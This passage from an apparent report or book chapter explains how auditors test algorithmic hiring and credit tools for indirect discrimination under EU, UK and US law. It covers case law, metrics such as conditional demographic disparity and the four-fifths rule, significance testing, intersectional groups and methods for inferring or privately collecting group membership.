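The leading case on statistics, *Seymour-Smith* (1999), began when two British women lost their jobs after about fifteen months. British law then protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years' service. In the figures before the European Court of Justice, 77.4% of men met that condition, compared with 68.9% of women. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Indirect Discrimination* (1999), the best approach is to compare the proportion of men who qualify with the proportion of women who do. This compares selection rates, as demographic parity does.

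The Court did not say how far apart the rates must be. Wachter and colleagues read the ruling as a finding that the gap was too small, but according to the press release, the Court left the degree of disparity to the national court. British judges disagreed about whether the gap was large enough. According to a judgment on BAILII, a database of British case law, the Divisional Court did not consider the proportion of women "considerably smaller", and the Court of Appeal then ruled for the claimants. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords accepted that the gap needed a justification, but the House held that the government had provided one.

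The disparity would not have counted as adverse impact under the four-fifths rule, since the women's qualifying rate was 89% of the men's. It looks larger when comparing exclusion rates. The challenged rule excluded 31.1% of women and 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to go without protection.

In a Spanish pension case, the Court also chose the comparison group. Violeta Villar Láiz had worked part time for much of her career. Spain calculated her pension as 53% of a base amount, but she argued for 80.04%, the rate she would have received if her part-time years had counted as full-time ones. The European Court of Justice's *Villar Laiz* (2019) reports that 24.38% of female employees in Spain worked part time, against 7.37% of male employees, and that women made up about 75% of part-time workers. The Spanish government instead cited the pensions it had granted under the rule between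 2014 and 2017, of which only about 60% went to women.

Instead of using either population, the Court told the national judges to compare only people who worked less than two-thirds of full-time hours, about 65% of part-timers, because a correction in the Spanish formula protected the rest. The judgment does not break that 65% down by sex.

Spain argued that people who pay less into a contributory system should receive less. The Court accepted that aim but rejected the means, because part-time wages had already lowered the base amount and reducing the contribution period as well cut benefits more than proportionately. A scoring tool that deducts points both for a career break and for the resulting lack of experience might meet the same objection. An American tester might have missed the problem, because 75.62% of women and 92.63% of men did not work part time, which gives an impact ratio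 of 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold.

The Court has not always followed its own preferred comparison. In a 2024 case, a German dialysis provider paid overtime supplements only above a threshold that was the same for full-time and part-time staff. According to Kliemt.blog (2024), women were 77% of the workforce, 85% of the part-timers and 68% of the full-timers, so they were the majority of both the group the rule disadvantaged and the group it favoured. Grant Thornton, an advisory firm, reports that the make-up of the full-time group did not need to be considered, which is hard to reconcile with *Seymour-Smith*. The full comparison would also have favoured the claimants, because the three percentages imply that roughly 58% of the women and 35% of the men worked part time. The Court left the finding of disadvantage to the German court. But it rejected both of the employer's justifications,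 one of which was that the threshold discouraged overtime (ETUCLEX, *Joined Cases IK (C‑184/22) and CM (C‑185/22) v KfH*).

In other judgments the Court has used phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more". Wachter and colleagues found a few of the figures behind these phrases. Women made up 80%, 87% and 87.9% of the disadvantaged group in cases where the Court found apparent discrimination. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought 60% would probably not be enough. These percentages can't serve as thresholds for selection rates because they also depend on how many women are in the workforce.

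The relevant population depends on whom the rule covers. The Court refused to rely on figures for Berlin when the rule applied throughout Germany, but it accepted figures for Bavaria when the rule concerned Bavarian civil servants. If a multinational company uses a recruitment tool, the population could be everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only the qualified applicants, and each choice can produce a different gap. In a case about a Danish lender that asked a borrower born outside the EU for extra identification, the Court also held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin.

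### The argument against automating the test

Wachter and colleagues call the European courts' case-by-case approach *contextual equality*, and they argue that software cannot reproduce it. Before comparing two percentages, someone has to decide how widely the rule applies, whom it disadvantages, who is in a comparable situation, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit. European judges decide these points on the facts of each case, taking account of local history and politics. A developer who builds a metric and a pass mark into a system decides them in advance for everyone, without a judge's authority.

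Automation also removes the clues that used to prompt these claims. The Court needed no statistics to see that a hiring preference for people who had done military service disadvantaged women, because Germany conscripted only men. The effects of a model with hundreds of inputs are rarely so obvious.

The argument is convincing about the legal verdict but less so about measuring disparity. Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be either, yet American testers still calculate selection rates. Some of the variation in the European cases looks more like inconsistency than sensitivity to context. Wachter and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they want systems to produce standard statistics as an early warning and leave judges to interpret them.

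One of the inconsistencies is particularly bad for minorities. In several cases on part-time work, the Court only checked whether women formed a large majority of the people the rule disadvantaged, a test that Wachter and colleagues call *negative dominance*. They imagine a company with 100 white and 10 Black employees that adopts a rule disadvantaging all 10 Black employees and 10 of the white ones. Black employees are not a majority of the disadvantaged group, so the test detects nothing, even though the rule harms every Black employee and only a tenth of the white ones.

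### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different statistic, *conditional demographic disparity*, which they adapt from earlier work by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders. Let A be a protected group's share of the people who receive the favourable outcome, and D its share of the people who do not. Demographic disparity exists when D is greater than A, which happens exactly when the group's selection rate is below that of everyone else. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some set of attributes R:

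D_R > A_R

In the hiring example, group B makes up 28% of the applicants the company interviews and 41.3% of those it rejects, a gap of 13.3 percentage points. Now suppose that the company considers five years' experience relevant to the job, and that the applicants divide as follows.

| | A interviewed | B interviewed | A rejected | B rejected | B's share of interviewed | B's share of rejected |
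| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five years or more | 60 | 15 | 300 | 85 | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Less than five years | 12 | 13 | 228 | 287 | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| All applicants | 72 | 28 | 528 | 372 | 28.0% | 41.3% |

The gap is 2.1 points among experienced applicants and 3.7 points among the others. The average, weighted by the number of applicants in each row (460 and 540), is 3.0 points. Most of the original gap existed because 60% of group A had the experience, compared with 25% of group B.

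Wachter and colleagues illustrate the measure with well-known graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. Across six departments, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the admitted ones. When the data are conditioned on department, women made up 40% of the rejected and 42% of the admitted. The figures differ because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

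They advise testers to report the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance, because even a trivial gap will be statistically significant in a system that scores millions of people. They also warn against testing every possible combination of attributes, since some combination will show a gap by chance.

### Who decides which factors are legitimate

The result depends heavily on R, and a company that chooses R freely can make almost any gap disappear. If Spain had conditioned on working hours and pay, the disparity would have vanished, because men and women with the same hours and pay got the same pension. The Court nevertheless held that the rule went further than necessary. Duke Power could likewise have compared only men with diplomas.

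Conditioning on experience assumes that the employer may rely on experience, but the employer would have to justify that reliance in court. If group B consists of women, and many of them lack five years' experience because they took time out to raise children, the 3.0-point figure shows that their disadvantage comes mainly through the experience requirement, not that the tool treats them well.

Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of factors to the courts. That is right in principle, but a court may not consider the tool until years after its release, if ever, and the company has to choose factors before then. A cautious tester would therefore report the unadjusted gap first, then each adjusted figure with the reason for adjusting for that factor. The unadjusted gap is evidence of a particular disadvantage, while the adjusted figures mostly bear on whether that disadvantage is justified.

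### The AI Act's provisions on bias

The EU's AI Act is largely product safety law, so its duties do not depend on a claimant who has suffered a disadvantage. It regulates the *providers* that develop high-risk systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Three of its provisions deal expressly with bias:

- Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination of the training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law".
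- Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. EU law limits how far a provider may do this by favouring one group, and the Act allows some processing of sensitive data for bias testing.
- Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after their release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

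A hiring tool that retrains on its own choices can create a feedback loop. If it seldom selects people from group B, it collects few examples of successful employees from that group and may then rate the next applicants from group B even lower.

Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* why the AI Act does not necessarily require providers to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds. Those metrics describe a system's outputs, whereas Article 10 regulates the data that go into it. Article 15(4) covers outputs, but it doesn't apply to a tool that the vendor trains once and then leaves unchanged. The Act does not define "bias", and researchers have done much less work on measuring bias in data than on comparing outputs.

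Meding is right that the Act does not prescribe a metric, but providers will find it hard to comply without looking at outputs. Whether a skew in the data is "likely" to lead to discrimination depends on what the model does with the data. As Meding notes, Article 9 also requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and their technical documentation must cover the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". The older directives still apply to the results whichever metric a provider chooses, so a tool built on carefully examined data can still discriminate indirectly.

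These duties do not yet apply to hiring or credit tools. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards to supply the missing detail. Meding doubts that the standards can supply all of it. A standard has to stay within the Act, so if the Act requires tests only of data, the standard cannot simply add a duty to test outputs.

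### Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010

British law developed alongside EU law and still closely resembles it. The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has separate legislation. Under section 19, a provision, criterion or practice is indirectly discriminatory if four things are true:

1. The employer, lender or other defendant applies it, or would apply it, to people who do not share the claimant's protected characteristic.
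2. It puts, or would put, people who share that characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others.
3. It puts, or would put, the claimant at that disadvantage.
4. The defendant cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) points out that the practice need not disadvantage every member of the group, and that claimants don't have to prove why the disadvantage arises. Claimants challenging an opaque model can therefore rely on the gap in outcomes without tracing it to a particular input. British courts resist fixed statistical thresholds. Since 2024, people outside the protected group who suffer the same disadvantage have also been able to claim.

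The fourth element usually matters most for a scoring tool. Getting its money back is a legitimate aim for a lender, but the lender must also show that the score is an appropriate and reasonably necessary way to achieve that aim, given the harm to the group. Sargeant and Magnusson add that the less harmful alternative may be deciding without an algorithm.

Testers should check for direct discrimination first, because in Britain it generally cannot be justified unless the characteristic is age. Neither good motives nor an accurate prediction excuses it. The ban also covers exact proxies. For instance, when men and women had different statutory retirement ages, a rule that relied on statutory retirement age discriminated directly by sex.

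### Conditional estimation parity

Sargeant and Magnusson argue that the usual metrics miss a distinction that matters in law, between a real difference in risk and a mistake by the model. They define the model's error for each person as

ε = p̂(y | x) − p(y | x_true)

Here p̂ is the probability that the model assigns to an outcome y, such as default, and p is the person's true probability. *Conditional estimation parity* holds when the average error does not depend on the protected trait x_p among people with the same legitimate features x_l:

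E[ε | x_p, x_l] = E[ε | x_l]

A model might predict a 10% risk of default for one group of borrowers and 14% for another group with the same income and debts. If the true risk is 10% in both groups, the model's average errors are 0 and 4 percentage points, so parity fails. If the second group's true risk is 14%, both errors are 0 and parity holds, even though the predictions differ.

Nobody observes the true probability. A lender can compare predicted with actual defaults in each group, but only for people it lent to, and past discrimination may have affected those records too.

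Section 19 also applies when there is no error. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a shop that sets a minimum height for staff so that everyone can reach the top shelves. The manager can measure height perfectly, but the rule still puts women at a disadvantage that the shop must justify. Estimation parity is therefore more useful for judging whether a practice is proportionate than whether it causes a disadvantage.

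Sargeant and Magnusson found no reported British judgment on algorithmic discrimination in a comparable setting, so they apply their framework to a decision of Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. Its scoring system awarded points based on how common bad credit records were among people of the same gender, age, first language and place of residence, and the bank did not ask about his income or finances. Women scored higher than men, and the bank would have approved him if he had been a woman. Swedish speakers also scored higher than Finnish speakers.

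The tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but not that the bank's method was proportionate. It prohibited the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine. It found that the bank should have considered the man's own income, debts, assets and employment. The tribunal did not rule out that age might be relevant for young people with little credit history. It rejected place of residence because the bank had no evidence that an area's average helped predict an individual resident's ability to repay. Gender was unacceptable even if it was predictive, because EU law bars its use as an actuarial factor in financial services.

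Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the system violated conditional estimation parity, because it ranked the language groups differently even after allowing for legitimate variables. But they base "true" risk on the tribunal's view that the groups should not differ in creditworthiness, not on repayment data. The tribunal also objected to judging an applicant solely by the behaviour of other people. A statistical score with equal error rates for every group could still be open to that objection.

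## Choosing the groups and obtaining data on them

The law that governs a tool determines which traits an auditor has to test. It rarely specifies how finely to divide a trait or whom to compare each group with, and both choices can change the result.

An auditor who tests race and sex only separately can miss a severe disparity. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 1,000 applicants for interview, with these results:

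| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 350 | 28 | 8.0% |
| White women | 350 | 42 | 12.0% |
| Black men | 150 | 22 | 14.7% |
| Black women | 150 | 8 | 5.3% |

The tool interviews 70 of 700 white applicants, 30 of 300 Black applicants, 50 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women. Each rate is 10%, so demographic parity holds exactly for both race and sex. Yet a Black woman is only about a third as likely as a Black man to get an interview. Grazioso and colleagues trace the name for this problem, *fairness gerrymandering*, to the computer scientist Michael Kearns and co-authors, who borrowed it from the practice of drawing electoral districts to rig the result.

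The size of the disparity depends on the comparison group. Black women are selected at 0.36 times the rate of Black men, the group selected most often, 0.49 times the rate of everyone else combined, and 0.67 times the rate of white men. All three ratios are below four-fifths, but with a milder disparity, only some of them might be.

Courts differ on whether a discrimination claim can rest on a combination of traits. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a US appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it does not discriminate against Black men or white women. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the European Court of Justice declined to find discrimination on combined grounds when neither ground supported the claim alone. The disparity in the table might therefore support a claim in Texas but not in Ireland.

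Real tools do treat people differently based on combinations of characteristics, such as sex and age. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, describe the EEOC's case against iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Under those cutoffs, the software would have rejected a 57-year-old woman because of her age, but not a man of the same age.

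### Small groups

Combining traits quickly produces many small groups. Two sexes, seven racial categories and three age bands make 42 groups, and adding a yes-or-no question about disability makes 84. With 1,000 applicants, the average group has 12 members, and a tool that interviews 10% of applicants would select about one of them. One more interview would double that group's selection rate. Even a large dataset may not help much, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of traits, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes.

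A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, a study of fairness monitoring on the job platform InfoJobs, give the usual approximation. For a selection rate p in a group of n people, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 150 Black women in the table, this gives a range of 1.7% to 8.9%. If the group had 15 members and one interview, it would give −6% to 19%, even though a selection rate cannot be negative. He and colleagues suggest other formulas for small samples, such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 1% to 30%. A range that wide is compatible with both near-total exclusion and generous treatment.

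*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called *significant excess* to account for this uncertainty. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. In the table, the selection rate of Black women is 5.5 percentage points below everyone else's. The simple formula for a difference between two rates gives an interval of 1.3 to 9.6 points, so the significant excess is 1.3 points. If the tool interviewed one of 15 Black women and nine of the other 85 applicants, the gap would be 3.9 points and the significant excess zero.

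A small group can suffer a large disadvantage and still produce an interval that contains zero, so a zero excess is not evidence of fair treatment. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) objects that some metrics "lower the fairness bar" for smaller groups. Weighting each gap by group size, as Kearns and co-authors do, seems open to this objection, because a gap that affects 15 people counts a tenth as much as the same gap affecting 150. New York City's audit rules go further by letting auditors exclude very small categories from the calculation. A more informative report would give the count and interval for every group and describe uncertain results as unresolved.

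Pooling several job openings produces larger groups, but it can hide disparities. If a minority does badly in ten small departments and normally in one very large department, the pooled rate will look nearly normal. He et al. therefore recommend reporting two averages, one weighted by the number of applicants and one that counts each department equally.

### Why the data are missing

Auditors often have no record of who belongs to which group. In American credit law, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, but the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to report these traits. Borrowers suing Navy Federal Credit Union over its mortgage decisions cited research based on those reports. Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled a case in 2007 over allegedly discriminatory insurance premiums, it could not notify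 the people who might have had a claim, according to Chien and colleagues. They add that some companies defend not having such data as a form of fairness, though the main effect is to make violations harder to prove.

In the EU, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, as Grazioso and colleagues point out. A European employer can therefore test a tool for sex discrimination under the ordinary data protection rules but needs an Article 9 exception to test it for race discrimination.

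Consent is one such exception, but it must be freely given, and job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. He and colleagues conclude that a hiring company generally cannot rely on consent.

Even where an employer is allowed to ask, many applicants don't answer, and those who do may be unrepresentative. Suppose 150 applicants identify themselves as members of a minority and 15 of them get interviews, a rate of 10%. Another 200 applicants, of whom 10 get interviews, leave the question blank. If the minority includes all 190 unsuccessful non-respondents and none of the successful ones, its true rate is 15/340, or 4.4%. If it includes all 10 successful non-respondents and none of the unsuccessful ones, the rate is 25/160, or 15.6%. These bounds need no assumption about who leaves the question blank, but they are often too wide to be useful. An auditor can narrow them by giving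 more weight to respondents who resemble the non-respondents in education or experience. That works only if, among people with the same education and experience, minority applicants are as willing to answer as others.

### Inferring race from surname and address

American auditors often estimate race instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of the area where a person lives:

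P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a white American is four times as likely as a Black American to live in a particular neighbourhood. The two products are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so BISG gives every resident with that surname, including those who are Black, a 2.4/2.8 ≈ 86% chance of being white.

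Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, checked BISG against voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race. BISG correctly identified 85% to 87% of white voters but only 49% to 53% of Black voters, and it tended to misclassify members of minorities in wealthier neighbourhoods as white. BISG normally uses much smaller areas than the counties in this test, so its usual error is probably smaller. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, identified 80% to 82% of the Black voters from full names and counties, and the first names helped considerably.

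Errors also vary by sex, which matters for an audit of groups defined by both race and sex. Dasanaike's *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) examined more than 38 million voters in six states, using a version of the method that adds first names. The method classified 65% of Asian men correctly, but 55% of Asian women. Much of the difference came from women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race. In North Carolina, the method identified 11% of the Hispanic women who had done so as Hispanic. Using their earlier surnames raised the figure to 51%.

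These mistakes can make a lender look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender approves 70% of 1,000 white applicants and 50% of 1,000 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.71. An auditor's method randomly mislabels half of the Black applicants as white and 13% of the white applicants as Black. The measured approval rates are then 62.7% for applicants labeled white and 54.1% for those labeled Black. The ratio rises to 0.86, and the lender passes the four-fifths rule.

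Real errors in inferring race vary with income, but *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) finds that, like random ones, they generally shrink the estimated disparity. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted measured approval gaps by up to 43%. McCartan and colleagues offer a statistical correction, which assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded traits. Marriage can violate that assumption, because women who marry across racial lines may differ from other women of their race in ways that affect the outcome.

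BISG is therefore more useful for detecting a disparity across thousands of decisions than for identifying the people it harmed. The Justice Department accepted a privacy-enhanced version of BISG for monitoring Meta's housing advertisements. An auditor who finds no disparity with BISG should be more cautious than one who finds a disparity, because the method tends to hide disparities.

### Computing a metric without seeing the data

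He and colleagues designed a way for European employers to measure disparities without learning any applicant's traits. An independent organisation, such as a research centre, asks applicants about their traits after they receive their hiring result, so refusing cannot affect the decision. It codes each answer as a number and uses a random number to split it into two *secret shares*, neither of which reveals anything alone. If the code for an applicant's ethnicity is 2 and the random number is 731, the employer receives 733 and the independent organisation keeps −731. The organisation then deletes the original answer and the random number.

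The two organisations then run a joint calculation called *secure multi-party computation*. It adds the shares and checks each applicant's group in encrypted form, releasing only aggregate figures such as a group's selection rate. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer cannot tell who took part.

InfoJobs tried the system on 1.78 million applications from about 688,000 candidates. The calculation took 46 minutes, which shows that the method can handle a large platform's data. But InfoJobs used only age and gender, which candidates had already given it, and it acted as the independent organisation itself. The trial therefore did not test whether applicants would trust an outside body with their ethnicity or health, or whether enough of them would answer. The privacy guarantee also depends on the two organisations not combining their shares.

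### The AI Act's exception for sensitive data

Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using special categories of data to detect and correct bias. Meding cites it as an example of the Act granting providers rights as well as imposing burdens. This narrow exception did not cover employers that merely used a system, and it was tied to the duty to examine training, validation and testing data.

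The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, deleted Article 10(5) and moved its exception to a new Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems can still use the exception, and Article 4a(2) extends it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, though it does not oblige them to test for bias. According to Recital 9, the exception should be available before the high-risk duties apply, so that providers can prepare.

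The processing must still be strictly necessary, and allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The company must secure the data, restrict access, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in January 2026 to keep the strict-necessity test and define the exception's scope clearly.

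The amendment may also help with monitoring after a system's release. Writing about the draft, He and colleagues concluded that the exception would still cover only training, validation and testing datasets. The final wording of Article 4a(2) refers to "possible biases", especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs, and does not mention datasets. An employer could plausibly rely on it to check a hiring tool's actual selections by ethnicity, although the provider's own permission remains tied to Article 10.

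One condition is that the sensitive data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", which complicates outside audits. An employer that sends an auditor a file of applicants' ethnicities would seem to breach it. Secret sharing, which splits data into shares that reveal nothing on their own, might avoid this problem, but nobody has yet settled whether sending a share counts as transmitting sensitive data.

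### Age, skin tone and disability

Age is easy to record but hard to divide into groups. InfoJobs used three bands based on its own candidates: under 27, 27 to 37, and over 37. These may suit a platform with many young users, but they don't match the American threshold of 40, and the oldest band is very broad. Suppose a tool rejected everyone over 55 and treated everyone else alike. If people over 55 made up 15% of the oldest band, that band's selection rate would be 85% of the others', which passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor should therefore examine narrower bands, or plot the selection rate against age, before choosing the cut-offs.

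Skin tone has no natural boundaries at all. Researchers who test facial analysis software commonly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six categories, or the Monk scale, which has ten. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, object that such categories are coarse, that they take no account of the task, and that annotators from different cultures judge the same face differently. They instead estimate skin colour as a continuous measurement and choose boundaries that maximise

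Σ P(k) × (r_k − r)²

Here P(k) is the share of people in group k, r_k is that group's rate of favourable outcomes, and r is the overall rate. This favours large groups whose rate is far from the overall rate. On two face image datasets, it revealed more disparity than the standard categories did.

However, a search for the boundaries with the largest gaps will find some large gaps by chance. Shilova and colleagues report that their patterns were stable across the two collections, which makes chance a less likely explanation. An auditor using the method should likewise choose the boundaries on one set of data and measure the gap on another.

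Disability poses almost the opposite problem, because one legal category covers people with little in common. A video interview tool that scores eye movement might give blind applicants low scores but have no effect on wheelchair users. An average for all disabled applicants could hide the harm, while separate figures for each condition would usually involve too few people. Many applicants also prefer not to disclose a disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act partly avoids the need for such figures by forbidding employers to use selection criteria that screen out even one person because of a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Testing the tool with people who have different impairments may therefore reveal more than a selection rate.

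### Groups that no law names

Some systems disadvantage people who share no protected trait. A job applicant may do worse for using a particular web browser, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions*. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, calls these people *algorithmic groups*. Some groups are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others are defined by patterns in mouse movements or web traffic that no human could describe. Existing law applies if the pattern is a proxy for race or sex, but otherwise these groups generally have no protection.

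Wachter accepts that groups formed by algorithms, such as dog owners, fit the usual reasons for protection badly. Dog owners can give up their dogs, they have no history of oppression, and giving them a lower score does not express contempt for them. Wachter bases the argument for protecting such groups on the purpose of discrimination law. Its competing theories, Wachter maintains, all aim to secure access to goods such as work, credit and education, so that people can direct their own lives. A student who knows that a university wants good grades can study, but an applicant whom a model rejects for an unknown pattern of clicks cannot do anything comparable. Wachter calls this *artificial immutability*, meaning that the person could in principle change the trait, but the system is too opaque, vague or unstable for anyone to know what to change.

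It is hard to say where protection would stop. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each applicant define more than a million possible groups, and every rejected applicant belongs to many that had low selection rates. If all these groups had a claim, any selection would look like discrimination, and courts would have no reason to treat exclusion based on race as worse than exclusion based on the web browser an applicant uses.

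Wachter's theory offers a partial answer, because its test includes whether people can understand and influence the criteria, not only whether their group did badly. The theory would therefore cover a secret penalty for using a particular browser but not a published requirement for a driving licence. This also makes the proposal look more like a general rule that decision criteria must be stable, transparent and supported by evidence than an addition to the list of protected groups. Such a rule would help the applicant penalised for their browser without anyone having to define browser users as a group or count how many of them got interviews.

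## Testing for a disparity in who is selected

Once an auditor has chosen the groups and knows who belongs to them, testing for a disparity mostly means comparing selection rates. The auditor needs to calculate how large the gap is and, separately, how easily chance could have produced it. The two results often support different conclusions.

### Effect size, chance and practical importance

The hiring tool in the running example selected 72 of 600 applicants from group A (12%) and 28 of 400 from group B (7%) for interviews. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here it is 7/12, or 0.58, so an applicant from B was a little over half as likely as one from A to get an interview. The ratio measures *effect size*, or how large the gap is, and does not depend on how many people applied.

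*Statistical significance* does depend on that. A common test for two rates is

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, p is the overall rate (10%), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. The denominator is the *standard error*, roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if applicants in both groups were equally likely to get an interview. It is 1.9 percentage points, so the actual gap of 5 points is 2.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1% of the time.

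Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if that figure is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. American courts use similar cut-offs. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about Mexican Americans on Texas grand juries, the Supreme Court said that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

The calculation behind the 1% assumes that the groups had equal chances, so the 1% is not the probability that the tool is fair. A significant result also doesn't identify what caused the gap.

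The table compares the running example with a small employer that has the same rates and with a large job platform that has a much smaller gap.

| Applicants from A and B | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 and 400 | 12% and 7% | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| 60 and 40 | 12% and 7% | 0.58 | 0.8 |
| 600,000 and 400,000 | 10.1% and 9.9% | 0.98 | 3.3 |

With a tenth of the applicants, chance would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time. Rounded to whole numbers, A would get 7 interviews and B would get 3. If one of A's interviews had gone to B instead, both rates would be exactly 10%.

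On the platform, the gap is tiny, but the evidence that it isn't due to chance is stronger than in the original example. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of applicants, so if the rates stay the same, a hundred times as many applicants makes z ten times as large. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a large enough dataset will reveal small, idiosyncratic biases that may not justify legal action.

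Some courts therefore also consider *practical significance*, whether the gap is large enough to matter, though no formula determines this. The platform would have to give group B another 800 interviews to match A's rate, even though a ratio of 0.98 sounds trivial. In the running example, B received 28 interviews when equal rates would have given it 40, a gap few people would call trivial.

The measures can also give conflicting results for a single employer. If three of A's interviews had gone to B, z would fall to 1.94, just short of the conventional threshold, although the impact ratio would still be only 0.67. Even the choice of test can change whether a disparity counts as significant. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) cites a case against San Francisco in which one side's expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's exact test, while the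 other side's expert found one using a chi-squared test. An auditor should choose the test before seeing the results and report the actual figures, not just whether the disparity is significant.

The impact ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.81, so the first employer looks worse, although its gap is half a percentage point and the other's is 17 points. As in *Seymour-Smith*, the ratio also changes if an auditor compares rejection rates instead of selection rates. In the running example, the tool rejected 88% of A and 93% of B, a ratio of 0.95. Reporting the difference in percentage points alongside the ratio makes both problems visible.

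### The four-fifths rule

The *four-fifths rule* treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Watkins and Chen trace it to guidelines that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the figure, but they quote an anecdotal one. In that account, the drafters wanted a statistical test, but the staff enforcing the guidelines could not realistically carry one out. Some drafters favoured 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%.

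The federal office that supervised government contractors was using the rule by 1974, and four agencies included it in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. The agencies needed a way to choose among cases, since the EEOC alone faced up to 80,000 investigations a year by one estimate at the time. In questions and answers published in 1979, they explained that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to direct their attention to serious discrepancies.

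In their example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing each rate by the highest gives 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants. Only the last ratio indicates adverse impact, because it is below four-fifths.

Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made the group's applicants unusual. When an employer's numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider a longer period, or the results of the same procedure in similar circumstances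 elsewhere. The last option suits software because a vendor may have results from hundreds of employers using the same tool.

The four-fifths rule has a narrow official scope. The Guidelines apply to employment decisions and exclude age and disability discrimination. Watkins and Chen note that federal fair-lending regulations never adopted the rule, and that the Justice Department warns in its manual on federally funded programmes that the rule does not suit every type of disparity.

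The rule still strongly influenced employers. The agencies required validation studies, which are technical and expensive, only for procedures with an adverse impact. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 could usually avoid a study that an employer with 0.79 might have to do.

### How courts treat the rule

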